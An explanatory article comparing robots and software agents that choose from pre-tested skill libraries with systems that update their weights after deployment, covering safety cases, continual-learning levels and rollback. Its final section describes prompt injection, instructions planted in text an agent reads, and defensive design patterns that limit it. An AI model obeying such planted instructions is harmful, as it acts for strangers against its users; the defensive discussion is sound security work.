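# Choosing from a Library of Tested Behaviors or Adapting an AI's Weights in Deployment

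## The two designs and the arrangements between them

Robots and software agents that act with little supervision meet situations their developers never tested. Developers can prepare for this in two basic ways. They can build a collection of behaviors, test them before release, and let the deployed system only choose among them. Or they can let the system keep learning after release by changing the numbers inside its neural network in response to what it meets. The choice affects how much the system can do on an unfamiliar task and how well the tests from before release still describe it a month later.

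The idea of a stored repertoire is decades old. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, traces it to cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, computer models of the mind that kept know-how as rules pairing a condition with an action. The survey also traces it to reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties. In that field, an "option" is a small policy with its own rules for starting and stopping. The survey argues for reviving the idea because a coding agent that has fixed the same sort of bug a hundred times still works out the next one from scratch.

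### A hospital robot and an unfamiliar door

Suppose a hospital runs a delivery robot that carries medicines and linen between wards. The robot has 50 skills, which are reusable units of behavior such as driving down a corridor, calling the elevator or pushing open a door with a lever handle. The manufacturer vetted every skill, meaning that it tested the skill, reviewed it or proved properties of it before release. Then the hospital opens a refurbished wing where the doors have C-shaped bars for handles. None of the 50 skills covers these bars.

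In one version of the robot, the 50 skills form a library, the set from which the robot may choose, and a component called the selector decides which one to run. The selector compares the camera image with the conditions under which each skill may start. The closest match is the skill for straight push bars, so the robot tries that. The motors register resistance and the door stays shut. The selector tries the remaining candidates, and when none of them works, it stops the robot and calls a porter. The same thing will happen each time the robot reaches this door until the manufacturer ships a new skill for it.

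The other version begins with the same abilities but uses its failures as training data. After each attempt it adjusts its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine the network's outputs, and tries again. Eventually the robot opens the door, and the next morning it succeeds on the first attempt. Field adaptation means changing a system's weights after release in response to what it encounters in use. It gives the hospital a more useful robot, but the manufacturer has not tested the robot in its present form.

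### Weights, training and the safety case

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training repeatedly adjusts the weights on the basis of examples, until the network recognizes patterns and performs its tasks. In fine-tuning, developers take a model that has finished this initial training and train it on additional data, to suit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. Deployment then puts the system into operational use. Usually the weights do not change while the model is in use, and engineers call such a model frozen.

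A model is also only one part of a system. The robot's network is a model, while the system includes that network, the selector, the library, the sensors, the motors and any memory the robot keeps. A developer can freeze the model and let other parts change.

A hospital would reasonably ask for a safety case before letting a 100-kilogram robot drive among patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. For the library version, the argument might be that each of the 50 skills passed its tests in corridors like the hospital's, that the selector can start only those skills, and that the robot stops when no skill fits, which does little harm. A critic can dispute any of these premises (a robot that stops in front of a fire door does harm), but someone can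 check each one before release, and it doesn't change afterwards. For the adapting version, the first premise holds only until the weights change, because the tests were run on the original weights.

### Two real door-openers

Researchers have built robots fairly similar to both of these. In *DoorBot*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave a two-armed mobile robot six fixed routines: approach the door, grasp the handle, unlock a lever, unlock a knob, open the door, and drive through. The selector is a state machine, a hand-written chart of which routine follows which outcome. If the gripper misses the handle, the robot returns to the approach routine. If the motor current jumps while the robot is turning a lever, it tries the opposite direction. Neural networks find the handle and estimate where to grip it and which way it turns. Nothing in the design updates these networks during use.

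The team tested the robot on 20 doors and cabinets across a university campus, none of which had appeared in the training images, with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 90% of attempts overall, including every attempt on cabinets, but in only 76% of attempts on doors with crossbars. It never opened one door with a C-shaped crossbar, even when the team replaced the selector, the grip-finding network, or both with a general vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to their training set of 1,303 handle pictures, which was too small to include every shape. If they are right, the problem was perception. The six routines may well have included a motion that would open the door, but the robot could not tell where to apply it.

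The robot in *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (2024) had its weights updated in deployment. Its developers first recorded 120 demonstrations of a person steering the robot to open 12 doors, drawers and similar objects, and trained a network to imitate them. On eight new objects at Carnegie Mellon University, the network succeeded about half the time. The robot then made five attempts at an object, and a human operator scored each one +1 if the object opened, 0 if it did not, and −1 if a joint current crossed a safety limit, which also ended the attempt. A learning algorithm updated the weights, and the robot made five more attempts. After five such rounds, which took less than an hour per object, the average success rate had risen to 95%.

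The algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and is simple enough to write down. The network looks at an image *I* and assigns a probability π(*a* | *I*) to each possible action *a*. After an attempt with reward *R*, the weights move in the direction

E[ ∇ log π(*a* | *I*) · *R* ]

where ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more probable. A reward of +1 therefore makes the robot likelier to repeat what it just did, a reward of −1 makes it less likely to, and a reward of 0 has no effect. Practice alone could pull the network a long way from the demonstrations, so the full objective adds a second term: L = L(practice) + α · L(demonstrations). The constant α sets how strongly the old examples hold the network back.

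The 90% and 95% figures are not directly comparable, because the doors and robots differed and Wang's robot had no practice on each door, whereas the Carnegie Mellon robot had already had 25 attempts at the object in front of it. The Carnegie Mellon experiment includes a more useful comparison. On the two doors that were especially hard for the imitating network, one with a knob and one with a lever, the researchers also tried plain reuse. The robot replayed the motions from the stored demonstration whose picture looked most like the present scene. This worked in at most 10% of attempts, and never on the lever door. After adaptation, the robot opened each of these two doors 80% of the time. However, a set of recordings selected by picture similarity is a poor library. Wang's fixed routines, which respond to feedback from the motors, had a 92% success rate on lever handles without any practice.

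The Carnegie Mellon robot combined weights that changed in the field with a fixed repertoire of a few movement types (grasp, unlock, rotate, open). Changing the weights could alter which type the robot used and with what settings, such as where to grip and in which direction to turn, but could not produce a new type of movement. Its designers accepted this restriction because it let the robot learn from 20 to 30 attempts.

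### Four levels of learning after release

Most commercial AI systems fit neither version of the hospital robot exactly. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort deployed systems by where the effects of experience are kept. They start from a frozen system and add three levels of continual learning, or CL:

- A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. A bare language model that answers each request separately, without any chat history, is the plain case.
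- A system that learns within a session (CL1) gathers information in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, and loses it when the session ends. An ordinary conversation with ChatGPT works this way. So do agents that read the results of their own earlier steps.
- A system that learns through an external store (CL2) writes information down and reads it again in later sessions. Examples are chatbot memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, retrieval from a collection of documents, and "agent skills", the packaged instructions that Anthropic's Claude and similar agents load when a task calls for them.
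- A system that learns through its parameters (CL3) has its weights, or the architecture of the agent around them, modified by experience. The Carnegie Mellon robot belongs here, with most of the other examples still in research.

Formally, the system has an internal state *z* after every turn of every session, and it draws its response to an input *x* from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* keeps the value it had at release, so the same question gets a response from the same distribution no matter who asks it or when. At the other levels *z* changes, though at CL1 and CL2 all the weights stay fixed.

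An agent's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. For example, a coding agent might discover on Monday that a company's test suite fails unless a certain database is running, and write this in a skill file. On Tuesday it starts the database first, though its weights are the same. If it had drawn the wrong lesson on Monday, it would repeat the error on Tuesday. The agent can learn this way only because it can edit the file. Pacchiardi and colleagues define an external store as something the system itself can write to. A folder of skills that the agent can read but not edit may look the same to a user, but it doesn't let the agent learn from one session to the next.

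Learning at the second and third levels can also be separate for each user or shared by all users. If a hospital group owns 30 delivery robots and each adapts alone, the group soon has 30 different sets of weights. If the robots pool their experience, the group has one set, but a bad lesson learned by one robot reaches the other 29. Pacchiardi and colleagues say evaluators should ideally retest a system after every step of adaptation, but they consider this infeasible when the steps are frequent and differ between users.

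Their scheme leaves out one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions from the developer, on the ground that neither is continuous or autonomous. At least one product is hard to classify this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding tool Cursor trained its model Composer on its users' reactions. Each cycle collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from real use, converted them into rewards, calculated a change to all the weights, and tested the result to check whether it had become worse. If the results were good, the new version went live. A cycle took about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's changes to code were 2.28% more likely to survive, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Every copy of Composer was frozen between releases, but over a week its users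 were dealing with something close to a system that learns through its parameters.

### Closed and advisory libraries

People use the word "library" for two arrangements that give very different assurances. With a closed library, the system can execute only what the library contains. An advisory library informs a general model, which can follow an item, adapt it, or do something else.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that chooses each next step, and T determines when the skill has finished and control returns to its caller. R is the interface, a name with inputs and outputs, through which other software can call the skill. Skills differ from tools, such as a web search, which perform a single operation and contain no decisions, and from plans, which are normally discarded after one task.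 The policy π picks its next step from A ∪ Σ, where A is the set of primitive actions (a single motor command, a keystroke) and Σ is the set of skills. For the agent as a whole, a closed library limits the selector to picking from Σ or stopping, while an advisory library also leaves all of A available.

The selector in the closed version has 51 possible outputs, one for each of the 50 skills and one for "stop and call". A vision-language-action model, a general network that takes in images and written instructions and puts out motor commands, could replace the selector and be given the 50 skills to read. Faced with the C-shaped bar on the hospital's new doors, the model might hook a finger of the gripper behind the bar and pull. The door may open, or it may come off its closer. Nobody tested that motion, although no weight has changed. The tests of the 50 skills show what happens when the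 model follows a skill, but they provide little evidence about what happens when it departs from one.

Using a more capable selector does not by itself add routines to a closed library. When Wang and colleagues replaced their state machine with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and kept the rest of the robot the same, the success rate fell from 90% to 86%. The model sometimes ignored feedback, or instructed the robot to approach a door whose handle it had just grasped, but it was still choosing among the same six routines. However, a neural network supplies the settings for each routine, such as the point to grip and the radius of the turn, so even a closed library of six routines covers a range of motions, including some that have never been tested.

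The format of a language-model agent's skills can be a misleading guide to whether its library is advisory or closed. Many skills are plain text, which the software copies into the context window and the model interprets. Jiang and colleagues note that such skills are easy to write and audit, but are ambiguous and cannot be checked with ordinary software tests. Other skills are programs, which give the same output for the same input and which engineers can test in the usual way. Even a library of well-tested programs is advisory if the agent can also write and run new ones. OpenClaw, a popular open agent framework, is built on four tools: read, write, edit, and a command line that can run almost anything. Any library added to it is therefore advisory, whether its skills are text or programs.

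Some designs fall between these two. Workflow enforcement, as Jiang and colleagues call it, fixes the order of the steps but lets the model decide what to write at each one. A coding agent, for example, must write tests first, then the program, then run the tests until they pass, and it cannot skip a step. This guarantees only the order of the steps, and only while the rules stay in place. If an attacker changes the rules through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads, the guarantee is lost.

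### Five arrangements

When a library or a set of weights is allowed to change, much depends on who must approve the change and how easily someone can reverse it. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, grows its library by writing skills as short programs, trying them in the game, and keeping those that work, so success in the game is the only approval a skill needs. OpenClaw agents can also add skills, either by writing them or by taking them from a public registry that, by Jiang and colleagues' count, passed 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch. The hospital's manufacturer could let its library grow under far stricter rules, adding a fifty-first skill only after putting it through the same tests as the first 50.

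Learning tends to get harder to reverse as it moves from files into weights. A skill in a text file has a name and an author, and an engineer who distrusts it can delete it without changing the rest. An update to a network may change every weight, and the usual remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the whole network, which discards good lessons along with bad ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest preparing for this in advance. Their proposals include limiting how much experience a system accumulates so that evaluators can still predict its behavior, and adding circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back when a monitor raises an alarm. Either could be used in any of the last three arrangements below, as could an admission gate, a test that a new skill or set of weights must pass before use.

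| Arrangement | What can change in use | Who approves a change | How to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed fixed library | Only the choice of skill and the settings passed to it | The developer, before release | Reinstall the previous release; there is no learning to remove | The door robot with six routines |
| Advisory fixed library | The contents of the current session; the model can also act outside the library | The developer approves the library; nobody approves an improvised action unless a separate permission check exists | End the session; effects on the outside world remain | A coding agent with read-only skill files |
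| Library that grows | Skills appear, change and disappear; the weights stay the same | A human reviewer, an automatic test, or the agent itself | Delete the skill or restore its earlier version | Voyager; OpenClaw; the hospital robot with a fifty-first skill |
| Periodic tested retraining | All the weights, but only from one release to the next | The developer, on the results of a test suite | Put the previous version back into service | Composer, as often as every five hours |
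| Continuous weight updates | The weights, after every few attempts | Nobody approves individual updates; people set the rewards and safety limits beforehand | Restore a saved copy of the weights, if one exists, and lose everything learned since | The door robot that practiced at Carnegie Mellon |

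## How robots choose from behaviors prepared in advance

When a robot can run only the behaviors in its library, the selector determines how well it copes with a new situation. Two older designs have strongly influenced how engineers build selectors. In 2014, a team in France and Wyoming let a damaged walking robot try stored gaits and use each result to predict which gait to try next. In 2022, Google combined a language model's judgment of whether a skill would be useful with estimates of whether the skill would work. Most robots from 2025 and 2026 also use a language model, and several check after each skill whether it had the intended effect.

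### A map of 13,000 gaits

Complex robots break often. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, cite a team at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, whose machine ran for hours or at most days between failures. The usual remedy was to diagnose the damage with extra sensors and switch to a contingency plan engineers had written for it. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody wrote a plan for that kind of damage.

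In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that lets a robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Their robot has six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for measuring its own speed. A gait consists of 36 numbers, six for each leg, which set how far the joints swing and at what point in the cycle. Each number can take 21 values, which gives more than 10^47 possible gaits, too many for a damaged robot to search through.

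The team therefore sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot spends on the ground. With six feet and five possible values for each (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), this gives a grid of 5^6 = 15,625 cells. Each cell holds at most one gait, the fastest of its type found so far. The filled grid is a behavior-performance map, and an algorithm called MAP-Elites fills it before the robot is deployed:

1. Generate 400 random gaits and simulate each one for five seconds on an undamaged robot.
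2. Store each gait in the cell that matches its foot contacts, unless that cell already holds a faster one.
3. Copy a stored gait at random, give each of its 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing, simulate the copy, and store it by the same rule.
4. Continue until the total reaches 40 million simulations.

This took about two weeks on one 16-core computer and produced roughly 13,000 gaits. Allard, Smith and colleagues calculate in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) that a real robot would have had to walk for 6.3 years to do the same.

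### Select, test, update

The map gives a predicted speed for every gait, but the predictions are for an intact robot. When the robot's performance drops below a threshold that the user has set, it starts to correct them. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, on the assumption that similar gaits perform similarly. After *t* tests, the prediction for a gait *x* is

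μₜ(*x*) = P(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(measured speeds − speeds the map predicted for the tested gaits)

P(*x*) is the map's original prediction for gait *x*. The bracketed term is the list of errors found so far. The vector **k** contains the similarity of *x* to each tested gait, and the matrix **K** contains the similarities among the tested gaits. After a single test, the correction to the prediction for *x* is approximately the error multiplied by the similarity between *x* and the tested gait.

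The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μₜ(*x*) + κσₜ(*x*), where σₜ(*x*) is the uncertainty. A large κ would steer the robot toward gaits whose speeds are more uncertain. Cully and colleagues set it at only 0.05 because most of the exploration had already happened in simulation. The robot stops once its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait in the map.

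For example, suppose that a robot has lost a leg and that the map predicts (with invented numbers) 0.32 meters per second for gait A, 0.31 for B, 0.28 for C and 0.26 for D. The robot tries A, which depends on the missing leg, and measures 0.05, an error of −0.27. Gait B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, so its prediction falls by 0.22 to 0.09. Gait C has a similarity of only 0.05, so its prediction falls to 0.27, and D is so different that its prediction stays the same. The robot therefore tries C and measures 0.24. This is more than 90% of the highest remaining prediction (0.234, based on D's 0.26), so the robot stops searching and walks with C without testing D, which might have been faster.

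One bad trial can rule out a whole family of gaits. With the settings used on the real robot, each test noticeably changed the predictions for about 10% of the map. But the stopping rule is relative to the highest prediction, which falls if tests keep going badly. The robot may then settle for a slow gait because no gait is predicted to do better.

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions. In each condition, they ran each of eight separately generated maps five times, for a total of 240 runs. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always keeps three legs on the ground.

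| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait chosen from the map, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The robot reached its limit of 20 trials in two of the 240 runs. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it was not made for a robot with missing legs. A more informative comparison is the same kind of statistical search applied directly to the 36 numbers, without a map. That search did not find a working gait, so the quick recovery was largely due to the map.

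### Prepared but not vetted

The gaits were prepared before deployment, but each had run only in a simulator, on flat ground, with all six legs working. Some maneuver libraries come with mathematical proofs, but these gaits had only a predicted speed, which Cully and colleagues explicitly treated as uncertain. The robot first physically tried a gait when it was already damaged and in the middle of its task. Some damage could make the robot flip over, in which case the software recorded a distance of zero. A small laboratory robot can survive that, but a 100-kilogram hospital robot should not experiment this way near patients.

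During recovery, the robot learns which gait to use by updating its predictions, while the 36 numbers that define each gait stay as they were at release. This is a closed library with a selector that learns. An inspector could list in advance every gait the robot might use, but could not say which one it would choose after losing a leg.

The team also tested the method on an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Each map held more than 11,000 arm postures. The researchers damaged the joints in 14 different ways and ran each scenario with 15 maps. The arm succeeded in only 60% of runs in scenario 11 and 80% in scenario 12, while in the other 12 scenarios it always got within five centimeters of the center of the bin. In those two scenarios, the postures that would have worked on the damaged arm were so different from the ones that worked before the damage that the map didn't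 contain them. In scenario 11, the arm's median accuracy was lower than with a search that used no map.

Cully and colleagues attribute this to how they had sorted the postures. The arm's map had a cell for each position of the gripper, and MAP-Elites kept one posture per cell, selecting for postures that bent all the joints by similar amounts. If a joint later jammed, a more awkward posture might still have reached the bin, but MAP-Elites had already discarded it. Sorting by more characteristics would keep more alternatives but make the map larger.

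### Larger repertoires and safer trials

The original method treats recovery as a series of separate trials and ignores the robot's surroundings, so a robot facing a wall might test a fast forward gait. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues let a damaged robot recover while it carries on with its task. The robot has a repertoire of short movements, and a Gaussian process corrects the predictions of where each one is likely to take it now that it is damaged. A planner then simulates many sequences of movements, penalizes those that risk a collision, and picks the most promising. The robot executes only the first movement, for about three seconds, before it updates its predictions and plans again. A real six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to walk this way, without anyone carrying it back to a starting point between trials.

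All 13,000 gaits in the original map are for walking forward, but a robot in a maze also needs to turn and back up. Allard and colleagues note that adding behaviors makes it harder to select the right one, so they built a repertoire in three layers. The bottom layer moves one leg for a second, the middle layer combines six leg movements into a second of walking, and the top layer chains three of those together. The robot can also make the same three-second movement while relying on different legs. In simulation, a single-layer repertoire with comparable variety held about 72,500 behaviors yet reached fewer distinct positions than the roughly 3,000 behaviors in the top layer. On a physical robot with a missing leg, the layered design got through the hardest maze scenarios with 43% fewer actions than the best alternative.

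*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) builds the repertoire on the real robot instead of in simulation. After damage, the robot searches this repertoire with Cully's method. In simulated tests, this approach beat two competing methods when an upper-leg joint failed, but one of them did better when whole legs failed. That competitor keeps only near-optimal behaviors, so a more varied library was not always better.

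Researchers have also started to study the trials themselves and what happens after the search. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes related methods that choose trials under safety constraints, although these constraints hold only if the assumptions behind them do. Because a gait that works well for five seconds may not work well over a longer walk, the paper's own method evaluates a gait by its likely performance over repeated use, then measures the final choice in a separate run.

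### SayCan: would it help, and would it work?

A robot needs only a measure of speed to choose from a library of gaits, but a household robot has to work out which of its skills are relevant to an instruction like "I spilled my drink, can you help?" Language models are good at this, but they lack information about what a particular robot can do, so a model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner when the robot doesn't have one.

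Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved this with a system called SayCan. Every skill has a short text label, such as "pick up the sponge". Instead of letting the language model write a plan freely, SayCan uses it to calculate how probable each label is as the next step. It multiplies this by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed in the present situation, called an affordance:

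chosen skill = the skill with the highest value of p(label | instruction) × p(success | situation, label)

The multiplication is based on the assumption that a skill that fails makes no progress. The robot executes the skill with the highest score, adds its label to the text that the language model reads, and scores all the skills again. It repeats this until "done" has the highest score. Since the model can only score labels on the list, the robot can't choose a skill outside the library.

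In Google's robot, the affordance for picking things up comes from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To turn the network's raw output *v* into a usable probability, the team rescaled it to (*v* − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to the range 0 to 1. The other affordances are simpler, with navigation skills scored by distance, putting something down always scored 1, and "done" always scored 0.1.

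Suppose the robot hears about the spilled drink while in a part of the kitchen with no sponge in view. The picking network returns 0.23, which rescales to 0.1. The other numbers below are invented, except the fixed scores for putting down and "done".

| Skill | Usefulness, from the language model | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
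| Put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would have tried to pick up a sponge that isn't there, but the product is higher for finding one first. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the picking network might return 0.44, which rescales to 0.8. If the language model now gives "pick up the sponge" 0.7, the product is 0.56, and the robot will probably choose that skill. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real example where the language model scored picking up the sponge highest, but the affordances changed the choice.

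Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills in seven families, involving 17 objects. They did not give the selector skills that long tasks rarely need, such as knocking objects over, or skills that were too unreliable, such as opening drawers. The learned skills were vetted more thoroughly than the gaits had been. People tested each new version of a skill at practice stations, moved it to a real kitchen if it beat earlier versions, and only then added it to SayCan.

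The team gave the robot 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning was almost as accurate in the new room, but the robot carried out its skills less reliably. Without affordances, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%.

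The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and the affordances caused the other 35%. A common mistake on long tasks was to stop too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. This was partly a limitation of the models of the time. When the team replaced PaLM, then Google's largest language model, with a weaker one called FLAN, the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 61%. A better selector can therefore complete considerably more tasks with the same skills, at least when choosing the order of the skills is a large part of the problem.

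SayCan cannot make up for a poor skill. When the researchers later added drawer skills to the library, SayCan planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only a third of them, mostly because the robot did not open the drawer wide enough or failed to close it. SayCan also had no good way to detect such failures, so if a skill scored highly and then failed, the robot usually carried on as if it had worked. Ahn and colleagues said the system was limited mainly by the range and ability of its skills.

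### Checking after every skill

*UNMAKE* (Das, Neilan and Koskinopoulou, 2026) shows how much a selector gains from learning the result of each action. Its two-armed robot takes apart old electronics with three programmed skills: unscrew, pick and extract, and flip. The selector is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which isn't told which device is on the table or which parts to remove first. Software sends any request outside the three skills back to the model, so the library is closed. After each skill, cameras and image classifiers check the result and write it into a structured record, which the model reads before it chooses again.

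Das and colleagues compared this with a script that used the same arms, cameras and skills in a fixed order. Over 45 trials on a hard drive, a small PC and a laptop, the script completed 58.1% of the steps without help and the language model completed 89.7%. Of the script's 46 initial failures, 35 came from earlier mistakes. For example, if a screw stayed in place, the script still went on to pull at the lid that the screw was holding. Repeating the same action rescued only five steps after 124 failed attempts. The language model rescued 31 steps after 40 failed attempts, because it could go back to an earlier step, such as removing the screw.

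The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in recovery. In some trials the researchers had already removed a part, and the script's repeated attempts to remove it counted as failures. The image models had also been trained on pictures of the same three devices. However, the language model still completed 90.9% of the steps on another manufacturer's hard drive, which the overhead camera's detector had not been trained on.

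Checks can be wrong too. The classifier that detects whether a screw has been removed was wrong on two of 18 test images. *MobiAgent* (2026), a system for long household-type tasks, lists false reports of success among its four main types of failure. Its checking model sometimes marks a step complete when it isn't, because something blocks the camera's view or the check happens at the wrong moment, and the following steps go wrong.

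### Wrong choice or failed execution

Current robots fail much more often on long tasks than on single skills. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one vision-language-action model for all the skills of a simulated mobile robot, with a planner above it. The skill model succeeded in 80% of single tasks. On 20 longer tasks, which took two to 15 steps and required the robot to move around, the whole system succeeded in only 19 of 100 attempts. Some of this drop occurs because failures compound across steps. Seven independent steps with an 80% success rate each would all succeed only 21% of the time.

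The researchers traced each of the 81 failures to the first error from which the robot did not recover. The planner caused 21.0% of the failures, usually by losing track of what it had already done. Navigation errors caused 25.9%, such as when the robot went to the right area but stopped where its arm could not do the job. The remaining 53.1% were manipulation errors, such as a gripper closing slightly beside the object.

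They then improved the system without changing the skill model's weights. They gave the planner summaries of demonstration videos and a searchable memory of earlier camera images. They also added geometric routines that checked whether the target was within reach, moved the base if necessary and corrected the gripper's position. Success rose from 19% to 47% in simulation, and from five to 13 of 20 attempts on a real robot. A frozen set of skills can therefore succeed much more often when the rest of the system uses it better, though the improved robot still failed more than half the time in simulation.

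Other teams find a very different mix of failures. In *DROM* (2026), a language model breaks an instruction into skills and a second model generates the motions. The language model produced the wrong sequence of skills in 16.8% of 250 runs. Failed grasps accounted for 4.4% of runs, missed goal positions for 4.0%, and impossible motions for 0.4%. *UniManip* (2026), by contrast, reports more physical errors than misunderstood instructions. In its hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 60% of the time, failed to grasp the object 16% of the time, made motion errors 10% of the time, and misidentified what the instruction referred to 5% of the time.

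These percentages are hard to compare. *UniManip* counts errors before the robot has a chance to recover, while Wang, Li and colleagues ignore errors that the robot soon corrects. The tasks also differ in how much they depend on the order of the steps. It is too early to conclude that either planning or execution is the main weakness of skill libraries in general.

A score for the whole task also hides how good the individual skills are. If the robot drops the cup at step two, nobody learns whether it could have managed step five. *ManiUnit* (2026) therefore tests each skill separately, from a restored starting position and with its own goal, and varies the starting position in three ways. In the disassembly robot's laptop trials, the robot never attempted 19 of 120 steps, and Das and colleagues did not record why. Among the steps it attempted, extracting laptop parts worked the first time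 in 76.7% of cases, compared with about 90% for unscrewing, so extraction most needs work. Developers can then retrain such a skill on experience from the field or rewrite it. *ReSkill* (2026) rewrites skills. It records the cause of every failure, such as an empty grasp or an object that tilts after the robot puts it down, and an agent revises a skill when the same cause keeps recurring.

### When no skill fits

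Missing skills hardly appear in these statistics, mainly because researchers choose tasks that their library can in principle handle. All the devices that Das and colleagues tested are held together by screws. Their robot has no skills for unplugging cables, releasing clips or removing glue, though the team plans to add them. It therefore couldn't take apart a glued-together phone, however well GPT-5.1 planned, and the 89.7% figure doesn't measure how often such devices turn up at a recycling plant. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues left drawer tasks out of their 101 instructions and reported them separately.

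The designs also differ in what the selector does when nothing in the library fits. Cully's walking robot can't reject every gait, so it ends up with the best one it has found, even if that gait is useless. SayCan gives "done" its small fixed score so that the robot stops when no skill looks feasible. But the robot also chooses "done" after completing a task, so a user can't tell from this output alone whether it succeeded or ran out of options. The disassembly robot marks a step as failed after three unsuccessful attempts, which is more useful to the person who has to finish the job.

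*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a planner that chooses from skills the robot has already learned and falls back on basic movements only when none of those skills fits. These movements let the robot act outside its learned skills, so the library is advisory. The planner also estimates the chance of success with the available skills and movements, and fills in a yes-or-no field for whether the task needs a new skill. It can therefore report a missing skill before the robot has tried everything else.

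## How language-model agents choose among tools, skills and prompts

Agents that work with software also choose from prepared behaviors, such as database queries, scripts or pages of instructions. A language model usually makes the choice. Unlike a walking robot's selector, it is vulnerable to prompt injection, because much of the text it reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Some developers therefore let the model pick only from a fixed list and have ordinary code carry out the choice. Others give a general model written skills and let it choose how to use them.

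### A fixed list behind a language model

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that limit what planted instructions can achieve. The simplest is the action-selector pattern, in which the model works like a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one branch out of several. In a customer service chatbot, it works like this:

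1. A customer writes, "I can't get into my account."
2. The model translates the message into one entry on a fixed list: fetch a link to the last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point the customer to the payment settings.
3. Ordinary code carries out that entry.
4. The result goes to the customer, and the model never reads it.

The protection comes mainly from the last step. The model can't follow instructions planted in the order page because it never sees them. A customer can still send the model a manipulative message, but this can only make it pick a different entry. If the model also writes the reply, the system can first delete the customer's message from the context window so the message can't influence the wording.

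A closed library doesn't provide this protection by itself. Das and colleagues' disassembly robot also had a closed library, but its language model read the result of every action, which is how it recovered from so many errors. The action-selector pattern removes this feedback, which would do more harm than good for a robot inspecting screws. In an email inbox, however, anyone who knows the address can write part of the feedback.

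Other designs restrict the agent less. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could change what the email says, but could not add another action to the plan. The dual LLM pattern uses two models, the first of which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while the second reads that text but has no tools. The system stores the second model's answers, and the first model can pass them along without seeing their contents.

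Entries on a fixed list can also have blanks for the model to fill in, such as the customer number in a database query. Like the settings of the door robot's routines, these blanks allow more behaviors than the library has entries. For example, if a shop adds a refund action with blanks for the order number and the amount, its chatbot can refund five dollars or five thousand. A reviewer would need to limit the amount as well as approve the action.

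Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Of the ten applications they work through, the action-selector pattern suits only the customer service chatbot and an assistant that finds and organizes files. It doesn't suit their software engineering agent, which needs to read unfamiliar code and documentation and then act on what it learns.

### Prescribing from a short list

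In October 2026, Utah started a pilot that applies a closed list to a medical decision. Nolla Derm, an app from the New York company Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and refers patients with severe or complex cases to a human doctor. This referral has the same function as the hospital robot's "stop and call".

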